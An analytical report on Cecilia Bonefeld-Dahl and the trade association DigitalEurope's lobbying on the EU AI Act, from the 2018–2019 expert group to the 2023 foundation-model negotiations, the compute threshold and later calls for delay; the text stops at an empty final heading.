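# Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl and DigitalEurope's campaign for a lighter EU AI Act

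## Bonefeld-Dahl, DigitalEurope and the expert group on AI, 2018–2020

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is a Danish technology executive who has run DigitalEurope, the Brussels trade association of the digital industry, since 2017. The association (styled DIGITALEUROPE) lobbies the EU institutions for companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and SAP. Much of that work has concerned the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Bonefeld-Dahl and DigitalEurope accepted rules for risky uses of AI but opposed rules for the general-purpose models on which AI applications are built. They also argued that compliance costs too much, and later asked the EU to postpone duties it had already adopted.

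Bonefeld-Dahl came to lobbying from business. According to the European Commission's short biography, *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, she held international posts at IBM and Oracle, built up smaller companies in Europe and China, and founded GlobeIT, a cloud provider that also installed SAP's business software. In Denmark she sat on the board of the Chamber of Commerce and, after five years on the executive board of the national ICT association, became its chair in 2013. The European Internet Forum, which members of the European Parliament lead, adds that she chaired a Danish committee on export grants. DigitalEurope (2017) announced her appointment as Director-General on 1 March. She was still chief executive of her own company and knew the association from serving on its executive board.

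The post led to her current seats on the Commission's Industrial Forum, its High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, and a group that advises ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on certification. BIG Europe (2025), a Brussels think tank, listed all three seats when its members elected her vice-chair of its board. The European Commission also names her as a director of Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and as a former member of the advisory group on emerging and disruptive technologies that NATO set up in July 2020 with twelve outside experts. Her earlier seat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI matters most here.

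### DigitalEurope and its members

In late 2026 DigitalEurope had 137 corporate members and 45 national trade associations, and said its membership included more than 56,000 businesses. A figure that large must include the associations' own members, such as the companies in Germany's Bitkom. The European Internet Forum's biography of Bonefeld-Dahl, published while she was on the expert group, gave a figure of 35,000 companies, counted the same way.

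Accounts of DigitalEurope's direct membership differ. Klöver and Fanta counted 65 large companies, including Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, in *No red lines*, an article on the expert group that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English in 2019. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, treats the association as a voice of Big Tech. DigitalEurope (2026) rejected that description in February, saying that large technology firms were "a small part of a broad membership base" that includes manufacturing, healthcare and energy, that each member has one vote, and that all corporate members pay the same fee. A month earlier, its Washington lobbying firm, Vivid Strategies, had described it to an American audience as "representing leading US and EU technology companies" (US Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2026). The firm had previously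 registered to lobby for the association (Vivid Strategies, *Lobbying Registration*, 2025).

Both descriptions can be true. DigitalEurope's *Memorandum* (2025), a budget paper for its members, lists 14 organisations that joined that year, including Renault, the arms maker KNDS, JPMorgan and American Express. It also sets aside €110,000 for two unpaid full memberships, which implies a fee of about €55,000, a small sum for Amazon. But if every member has one vote, an association representing thousands of small firms has no more votes than a single multinational, so the figure of 56,000 businesses is a poor guide to whose view prevails inside DigitalEurope. In a survey of members' priorities for 2026, the EU's digital simplification package came first with 87 top-tier votes, and the implementation of the AI Act came second with 66.

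DigitalEurope is among the digital sector's ten largest spenders in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare what they spend on influencing the institutions. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reported on a study of the register by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. The ten together declared €49 million a year, and DigitalEurope's declaration had risen by about €1.2 million in two years. Citing the same study, Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, reported that DigitalEurope's staff held 27 access passes to the European Parliament, against 16 for Google and 11 for Microsoft. All the amounts are self-declared, and LobbyControl, in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data". It suspects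 some large lobbies of declaring too little and says at least 16 other declarations look implausibly high.

DigitalEurope's declared lobbying budget is only part of its total budget. For 2026 the association planned an income of €10.1 million, including €7.4 million from membership fees. It ties staff performance to how members rate its policy impact. In The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*, Bonefeld-Dahl attributed the growth to "the digitalisation of the European industries", from defence to finance. The list of new members supports her explanation, at least for 2025.

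### How the AI Act works

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on what people use AI for, and the law bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned uses, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, was added by a later amendment and applies from December 2026.

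High-risk AI systems are the category below the banned uses, and a system can fall into it under either of two annexes. Annex I of the law lists existing EU product rules, for example on machinery, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by those rules, or a safety component of one, and the rules already require an outside body to check the product. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including sorting job applicants, scoring exams, deciding on credit or public benefits, policing and border control.

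The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, provide for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. Before the system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the maker does this check itself; Annex I products go through the procedure set by their sector's rules. Harmonised standards are meant to translate these general requirements into engineering terms. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies.

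The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and its rules apply regardless of how a model is used. Developers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

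The law of 2024 phased all this in over three years:

| Original date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I systems |

The AI omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the two dates for the high-risk rules. DigitalEurope had listed this delay among the industry's "key wins" when it was still a proposal.

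### The Ethics Guidelines and the red lines

In June 2018, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI and gave Bonefeld-Dahl one of its 52 seats. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work for the Commission but writes in her own name, describes that work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had to deliver two documents: voluntary ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and advice to the EU and its member states on policy, investment and law. It published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 respondents, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

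The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. They start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements from them, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. They end with an assessment list of questions that developers can use to check a system against each requirement. Bonefeld-Dahl was co-rapporteur for that list, one of the members in charge of drafting it.

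In her statement on the day, in DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result "a breakthrough" and focused on the next step, in which companies, public bodies and citizens would try out the list before the group finalised it. She called this "policy sandboxing", after the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, and said it was the only way to "avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making". According to Smuha, the group ran the pilot because the Commission's nine-month deadline had left no time to test the list on a few real cases before publication, as the group had planned. The revised list appeared in July 2020.

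Two other members told the press about disagreements in the group. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, said the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report that the two held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text, which uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

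Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said that the industry members, especially Bonefeld-Dahl, were keen to play down the risks of AI. Pachl also said that Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her about this.

Pachl also objected to the make-up of the group. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and the lobby associations brought industry's share to 26, or half. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Pachl argued that SAP was effectively represented three times, through its own AI expert, through DigitalEurope, and through the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

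The allegation rests on what these two participants said, and both had lost the argument. Klöver and Fanta cite no minutes or marked-up draft showing who asked for which deletion. Still, the words were removed, and Bonefeld-Dahl passed up the chance to give another version.

Smuha in effect defends the process, without mentioning the quarrel over the term. The group decided by consensus, so no camp could impose its view, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but all of them signed. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a consensus rule also lets a determined minority hold out until a phrase is removed, and industry was not a minority in the group.

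Another section of the draft covered long-term risks, including the possibility that AI systems might one day become independent of human control. It was reduced to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, so industry was not to blame for this change. Smuha confirms that the members argued until the last hour of the last meeting about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and that the disagreement was often not between industry and the other members.

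Metzinger overstated his case when he said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. The passages that Smuha quotes describe certain rights as "absolute", with human dignity as the example, and advise against going ahead with a system where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The guidelines also kept covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns". But they lost a list of specific uses that are off limits, which is a real loss in a text meant to guide practice. In commentary partly reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. He thought that only the next Commission could realistically draw the red lines.

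The AI Act drew some of these red lines. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. It requires disclosure for systems that pass as human, but does not cover military AI.

### The recommendations on law

The group published its second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, on 26 June 2019. Bonefeld-Dahl was co-rapporteur for the chapter on governance and regulation, which she drafted with Pachl, who had made accusations against her that spring. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the talks had been heated from the start. Klöver and Fanta wrote that DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws.

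In DigitalEurope's (2019) statement that day, Bonefeld-Dahl again praised the pilot and the "inclusive and agile policy making" behind it. DigitalEurope highlighted the recommendations it liked: regulatory sandboxes, shared data, digital skills, and regulation that is based on principles, proportionate to risk and built on existing law. It added that it "would disagree with some of the recommendations" but did not specify which.

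The chapter also recommended, in Smuha's summary, that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns and consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before deployment compulsory for AI with a significant impact on people's lives. These recommendations broadly resemble the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed two years later. DigitalEurope did not include them in its list of favourites, but whether these were the points it disliked is a guess. The 2019 record therefore shows Bonefeld-Dahl helping to draft a chapter that pointed towards binding law while her association stressed the parts that would keep such law light.

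In *We need to be more ambitious*, a summer 2019 interview with scilog, the magazine of the Austrian science fund FWF, Bonefeld-Dahl said the term "artificial intelligence" was often misleading. The technologies so far were "only tools", she said, and aircraft had used AI to take off and land for decades. She worried that Europe was moving too slowly, held back by unfounded fears and "policy making based on populist views". Asked whether digital change called for a new European legal framework, for example in data protection, copyright and taxation, she answered that the first two already had rules, and that tax and other areas needed more time, studies and facts "before rushing out new rules". She saw no conflict between her work and the public good, and counted DigitalEurope's members as part of civil society.

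DigitalEurope would argue for years, broadly, that AI is a tool and that the law should regulate what people do with it rather than the tool itself. The request for more time had less success. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had already promised in July 2019 to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission published a white paper in that time, in February 2020, but did not propose a law until April 2021.

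## From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 deal

The day before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Bonefeld-Dahl (2021) set out her criteria for judging it in *Seven questions to ask when looking at the EU's new AI regulation*. She expected and welcomed a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how dangerous a use of AI is. She asked how precisely the law would define high risk, whether lawmakers had learned from the costly introduction of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and whether small firms would get simpler rules, more time and financial support. Her last question was whether a reader with €1 million to invest in an AI start-up would still choose Europe.

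Her most concrete objection was to the Commission's plan to extend conformity assessments, which the EU had designed for physical products such as toys and machines, to AI software. Software companies update their products constantly, whereas a toy hardly changes after it leaves the factory. Bonefeld-Dahl gave the example of a company that writes a patch for a security flaw. If the patch needs a new conformity assessment, users stay exposed for weeks while the company waits for approval. She added that most software companies working on AI were small and, unlike hardware makers, had no experience with such assessments.

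The next day, in DigitalEurope's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021), she called the proposal "a good baseline" and was pleased that the Commission had followed the expert group she had sat on and chosen a risk-based approach. She repeated her objection to product law, warned against enforcing the Act through 27 national processes, and asked for industry representatives on the planned European AI Board "on an equal footing with public stakeholders".

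The patch example does not fit the proposal well. In its initial findings that August, DigitalEurope (2021) acknowledged that a company would need a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and that EU product law requires an outside assessor only in specific sectors, such as medical devices. Most companies would therefore have checked a patch themselves, if they had to reassess it at all. Bonefeld-Dahl wrote before the proposal was published and may have expected something stricter. But the proposal left "substantial modification" vague, as DigitalEurope noted, and two years later the association was still asking for a clearer distinction between such changes and routine updates. Part of her complaint therefore stands, because a company that cannot tell which updates count may well delay them.

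### DigitalEurope's first findings

DigitalEurope supported the bans, the list of high-risk uses and the regulatory sandboxes. Its first complaint in August 2021 was that the definition of AI was too wide. The Commission had included statistical methods, logic-based systems, and search and optimisation, which much ordinary software uses. DigitalEurope suggested covering only techniques that might pose a high risk, for example because they evolve. That would have confused what counts as AI with what is dangerous, since a simple, fixed formula that rejects loan applicants can also do harm. By 2023 the association had settled for a definition in line with the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Parliament and Council were also trying to match the OECD's definition.

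DigitalEurope's second complaint was that the proposal placed most duties on providers, who develop a system, rather than on users, the organisations that use it (the law now calls them deployers). It argued that a provider cannot foresee every use of its system or know what data a customer will feed into it, and asked that providers and users be free to divide the duties by contract. It also thought the requirement for training data to be "free of errors and complete" almost impossible to meet. Developers sometimes deliberately train a system on faulty data to prepare it for real conditions.

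DigitalEurope's third complaint was about paperwork. Software companies would have to sign declarations of conformity, register their systems and use the CE marking, the label that shows a physical product meets EU rules. They would also face recurring costs for monitoring, reporting and repeat assessments. The association also pointed out that it is hard to write a technical standard for risks to fundamental rights, because they depend on the case, while engineers can usually measure safety risks. It therefore wanted a longer transition than the two years the Commission proposed.

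### How foundation models entered the law

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models, which many people called foundation models in the 2023 debate. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the governments in the Council added some. The Slovenian presidency first excluded general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. The French presidency then proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that might serve a high-risk use, and the Czech presidency proposed the full set of high-risk duties. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, DigitalEurope and its national members still backed the law's objectives. Their joint statement to member states, *The AI Act* (DigitalEurope, 2022), mentioned general-purpose AI only as a reason to refine the split of duties,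 again through contracts.

Parliament chose a different route on 11 May 2023, when two of its committees adopted amendments placing new duties on developers of foundation models, according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*. Article 28b of the draft applied regardless of how a model was used. Developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of copyrighted training material.

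"At first glance, the text today strikes a good balance", Bonefeld-Dahl said in DigitalEurope's *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023). After the full Parliament voted on 14 June, she called the result "something we can work with" in DigitalEurope's *'A text we can work with'* (2023). She welcomed self-assessment and agreed that most obligations for general-purpose AI should fall on deployers of high-risk uses. She criticised two extra assessments, on fundamental rights and sustainability, as unnecessary burdens. DigitalEurope noted that the late discussion of general-purpose systems might bring more companies into scope, but Bonefeld-Dahl did not object on either day to duties for foundation model developers as such.

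On 16 October, DigitalEurope took a firmer line in *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a paper for the final negotiations. It now considered most of Article 28b disproportionate, arguing that a model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot deal with risks that arise from decisions by companies building on it. It said deployers were "best positioned" to meet the law's full requirements, and developers should help them with documentation and information. DigitalEurope also wanted to exempt open-source foundation models, drop the rules on disclosing copyrighted training data and give companies at least 48 months to prepare. It correctly noted that the Commission's impact assessment had not examined rules for general-purpose AI. But it accepted that some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity at model level were "essential", provided that any requirements stayed general and covered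 only what developers could control.

### The tiers and the joint statement

Spain, which held the Council presidency, meanwhile proposed to grade the rules. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes three tiers:

- All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements.
- "Very capable" models, which the law would identify by the computing power used to train them, would face extra duties, including red-teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
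- General-purpose systems with very large numbers of users would form a separate tier.

The Future Society, a think tank cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, estimated that about ten companies would have "very capable" models, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. On 24 October the negotiators seemed close to agreement, with Parliament ready to give up uniform duties for all foundation models.

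In the second week of November, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change to pressure from national AI companies, above all Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared falling further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Parliament's representatives left a meeting early because there was nothing more to discuss. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, and proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets. Only repeated breaches could lead to sanctions. The next day the Commission offered a compromise that kept binding duties and added more for models posing a "systemic risk", which would initially be identified by computing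 power.

On 23 November, Bonefeld-Dahl and the heads of 32 national associations sided with the three governments by signing DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They backed the move to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency, and asked lawmakers to focus on sharing information and dividing responsibilities along the value chain, from the model's developer to the final deployer. They also rejected the upper tier, arguing that the idea of a "very capable" or "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". They presented the issue as protecting new European developers, writing "Let's not regulate them out of existence before they get a chance to scale".

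The statement took a harder position than the October paper, in which DigitalEurope had still accepted some general requirements on risk and security. Although it invoked new European players, DigitalEurope's corporate members that October included the largest American technology companies but neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha. Those two may well have agreed with the statement, but the established American companies had at least as much to gain from it.

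Other industry groups did not all agree. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), a separate group of technology associations complained on 27 November that the proposals were unclear and departed from the law's technology-neutral approach. The European AI Forum, writing with Aleph Alpha and two smaller firms, also rejected computing power as a criterion, but it wanted more regulation of closed models than DigitalEurope did. Under its proposal, developers who did not publish their model and its documentation would have to submit the model to external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards.

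### "At what cost?"

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) records that the negotiators reached a deal after three days of talks. They kept binding rules for foundation models and, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, a stricter regime for "high-impact" ones. Bonefeld-Dahl responded on 8 December in DigitalEurope's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023). She said DigitalEurope had fully supported an approach based on "the uses of AI, not the technology itself", but a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned that approach. Companies, she said, would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. She worried most about small software firms with no experience of product law, and wanted the EU to find ways to compensate for the extra burden.

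The rest of the statement was milder. DigitalEurope called the agreement a milestone and said the law, "if done right, can be a positive force for AI uptake and innovation". It looked to the technical work of the following weeks to settle the remaining issues and urged the EU to help smaller companies comply.

The description "last-minute" is hard to defend. The Council had been discussing duties for general-purpose AI since 2022, and Parliament's foundation model rules were in the text that Bonefeld-Dahl had found balanced in May. However, the upper tier and its compute criterion were new that autumn, and the final bargaining was rushed. The deal kept the approach based on uses, with banned and high-risk uses at the core of the law, and added a separate set of rules for models.

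She also treated complaints about product law and foundation-model rules as one. Small software firms that struggle with product law do so because they sell high-risk systems, which fall under the use-based rules that DigitalEurope supported. The duties for foundation models apply to the companies that develop them. The €300,000 compliance figure in the statement came from a study for the 2021 proposal, which had no rules for such models.

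### Rules for uses or rules for models

There is a good case for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In its October paper, DigitalEurope contrasted a customer service chatbot with a medical diagnosis tool. The same model might power both, and its developer may have no say in how companies use it. Strict rules for the model would burden both products. A law written around one kind of technology can also quickly become outdated. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google compared the upper tier to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

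The comparison supports Google less than it seems to, because red-teaming a finished model is a kind of crash test, and carmakers run crash tests themselves. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, explains why model developers have to do part of the work. Their choices of data and design affect every product built on the model, so one flaw can spread to thousands of products. If the training data is biased, those products will produce more discriminatory results, whatever the companies downstream do. Those companies also know less about the model, and a firm that rents access to a closed model usually cannot inspect its training data or repair it.

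Some risks also arise before anyone has chosen a specific use. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a model that can provide instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. A law that covers only a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring exams, would do little about a person who asks a general chatbot for such help. The developer is the one who can test for this ability before release and try to limit it.

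DigitalEurope's opponents wanted duties for both model developers and deployers. They did not claim that developers could prevent every harm downstream, and DigitalEurope was right that they cannot. But DigitalEurope's own argument partly supports its opponents' position. If deployers need information from the developer in order to comply, somebody has to make sure they get it, and a start-up has little power to obtain it by contract from a company the size of Google.

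The interests of small firms were therefore a doubtful reason for keeping model developers out of the law. Jascha Bareis argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that the three governments' plan would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller businesses. The European Digital SME Alliance, which spoke for 45,000 enterprises, also objected to placing a disproportionate burden on application developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* listed the Alliance's members among the supporters of including foundation models. DigitalEurope, which claimed at the time to represent more than 45,000 businesses, was telling lawmakers nearly the opposite about what small companies needed.

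*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, proposed reserving the heaviest duties for systemic models, whose developers tend to be large enough to afford compliance and whose failures would do more damage. This addresses much of DigitalEurope's concern about new entrants and is close to what the negotiators agreed. But it requires a way to identify systemic models, a category DigitalEurope wanted to drop.

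### The critics' account of the lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory saw the campaign against rules for AI models as an attempt by the largest companies to pass their obligations on to others. By its count, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn, 84 of them with industry. Documents it obtained show that Microsoft asked the Commission in March to regulate applications rather than the technology. By 13 October, Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models but wanted no others covered, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the upper tier. DigitalEurope's November position was closer to Google's.

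In a later article, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) said Mistral and Aleph Alpha played the decisive role. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers argued for regulating only applications, and the German government adopted that argument.

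The meetings prove access, and the timing of Germany and France's change of position makes influence likely. But they are weak evidence of DigitalEurope's role, since it is not among the main actors in either article. Its joint statement came five days after the three governments published the same idea, so it is better evidence of support than of leadership. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the deal a major victory for Big Tech because most of Parliament's binding obligations had gone, while Bonefeld-Dahl thought the model rules had upended the law. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", which suggests that her fears for European developers were exaggerated.

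### Measuring a model by its training compute

Article 51 of the Act addresses the measurement objection. A general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Developers can estimate the number of operations before they finish training, which makes the threshold more practical than arguing about what "very capable" means.

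The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware, and can add benchmarks. The "cannot be measured" claim was therefore wrong about compute and only partly right about capability, which tests measure imperfectly.

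The better objection was that the threshold was "not future proof." Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 5 × 10^22 three years later, a 216-fold reduction. A developer could then match a model from the time of the deal while staying far below the threshold.

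The rate is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, put it at sixtyfold a year for developers catching up with an existing capability. A commenter objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Three years at that rate would cut the compute needed 216,000-fold, which is hard to believe. Still, the catch-up rate is the relevant one for a fixed legal threshold, because regulators need to know how little compute a second company would need to reproduce a dangerous ability.

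Compute is still a useful indicator of capability, and the European AI Forum went too far when it said in 2023 that the two were not correlated. In the 2026 essay *My picture of the present in AI*, an AI researcher guessed that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, and more compute and spending on data for the rest. If that is right, compute helps to rank models of the same generation, but a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability every year.

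The threshold also starts to catch too many models. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 met it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The version of the Act in force since 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. If the Commission doesn't change it, the stricter duties will apply to more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while efficient new models below the threshold will escape them unless the Commission designates each one.

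## Competitiveness and the call to stop the clock, 2024–autumn 2025

When the European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, Bonefeld-Dahl turned from arguing about its text to the policies that should accompany it. DigitalEurope (2024) published her advice in five points. She welcomed having one set of rules instead of 27, but said the Act would add burdens that companies outside Europe would not face. She worried most about healthcare, where two start-ups, Denmark's Corti and Hungary's OnCompass, were already expanding in the US. She wanted more investment, coordinated tax incentives, an online portal where companies could look up their risk category, and authorities that answer within three months. She also asked the Commission and national governments to resolve conflicts between the AI Act and up to a dozen other laws, including the GDPR, the Data Act (which governs the sharing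 of data from connected devices) and the rules on medical devices.

The two start-ups are weak evidence against the Act, because none of its duties applied yet and a company can expand in America without leaving Europe. Her point about standards mattered more in the end. Harmonised standards for AI did not exist, and she suggested building on more than 100 global technology standards "instead of starting from scratch". Fifteen months later, DigitalEurope argued nearly the reverse. It said that nobody could simply reuse existing international standards, that standards bodies often had to start from scratch, and that the law should therefore wait.

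### Draghi and the case from growth

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave this campaign a broader theme with a report on Europe's competitiveness, which the Commission's president had requested. The report covered investment, computing infrastructure and advanced technologies as well as regulation. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Draghi warned in it that excessive regulatory burdens can make EU companies less competitive. Pinsent Masons reports that he called for simpler rules and for removing overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR.

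Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed the report the day it appeared, in DigitalEurope's *Our reaction to Mario Draghi's report* (2024). She said "the answer is not more regulation", adding that the EU had introduced four times as much regulation as the US since 2019 and that 30% of its unicorns, start-ups worth more than $1 billion, had left.

DigitalEurope turned the theme into a programme that November, *Winning the Tech Race*, subtitled "Cut-Simplify-Incentivise". "Cut" meant 80 amendments to 40 laws, "simplify" meant a more unified single market with an optional European business code, and "incentivise" meant spending at least a quarter of the EU budget on digitalisation. The AI Act had been in force for three months, and Bonefeld-Dahl acknowledged in her foreword that the programme proposed "significant changes" to it. One was to delay selected provisions until the relevant standards were available.

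The programme's section on reporting aimed for a 25% cut, the Commission president's own target. The aim of halving the burden came later, and was reported by Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, from a 2025 DigitalEurope conference. The head of the Commission's digital department also promised there that his department would introduce no new regulation for five years. In June, DigitalEurope's *The Executive Brief* (2025), which Bonefeld-Dahl co-signed, called for cuts of 50% "in line with Draghi's recommendations". That overstates Draghi's support, because according to *BTW 2025* he proposed the 50% cut in reporting duties for small and mid-sized companies, while DigitalEurope wanted it for industry as a whole.

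The growth argument also has a timing problem. Bonefeld-Dahl wrote in her foreword that European growth had stagnated for 20 years, but the AI Act's main duties had not yet begun, so the Act cannot have caused the stagnation. A better version of the argument is that Europe is already behind and cannot afford extra costs, but this depends on how large the costs are and what else holds companies back. In DigitalEurope's *Europe can be the AI Continent if we act now* (April 2025), she said Europe had the talent and the companies but was "still missing one thing: market demand". Two months later, the brief she co-signed blamed overly complex regulation "above all".

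To illustrate the problem of overlapping laws, the brief described a consultancy that had built a tool to help a government agency screen job applicants. The AI Act would require the company to test the tool for bias, which in practice takes data on attributes such as ethnicity. According to the brief, the GDPR allows the use of such data only with each applicant's explicit consent, and the company gave up the project. But DigitalEurope explained in a separate paper published the same day that the AI Act has an exception for bias testing. It considered the exception too narrow, because companies may use the data only when "strictly necessary" and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These limits are a reason to redraft the exception, but they do not show that the two laws make such a tool impossible.

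### The AI Liability Directive

The November programme also opposed a second AI law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022. Someone who sues over another party's fault normally has to prove the fault, the damage and the link between them. That link is hard to prove with AI, because the company holds the evidence and even experts may struggle to explain a system's output.

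The directive would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. If a claimant showed that the company had breached a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that influence unless the company disproved it. A rejected job applicant who suspected discrimination could have asked for the documents on the training data and, if they revealed a breach, relied on the presumption. The applicant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

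DigitalEurope called the directive "simply not needed" because the EU had just extended another law, the Product Liability Directive, to software, including AI. It said there had been no examples where extra legislation was needed. The objection is strong for physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive spares victims from proving fault and has its own disclosure rules and presumptions. But it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination or invasion of privacy alone, so it would not help the job applicant.

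In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The consumer organisation BEUC had wanted a stronger law because, under the proposal, consumers would still have to prove the fault of a company whose system they could not inspect. The withdrawal left claims such as the job applicant's to the ordinary liability rules of 27 countries.

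### A delay tied to standards

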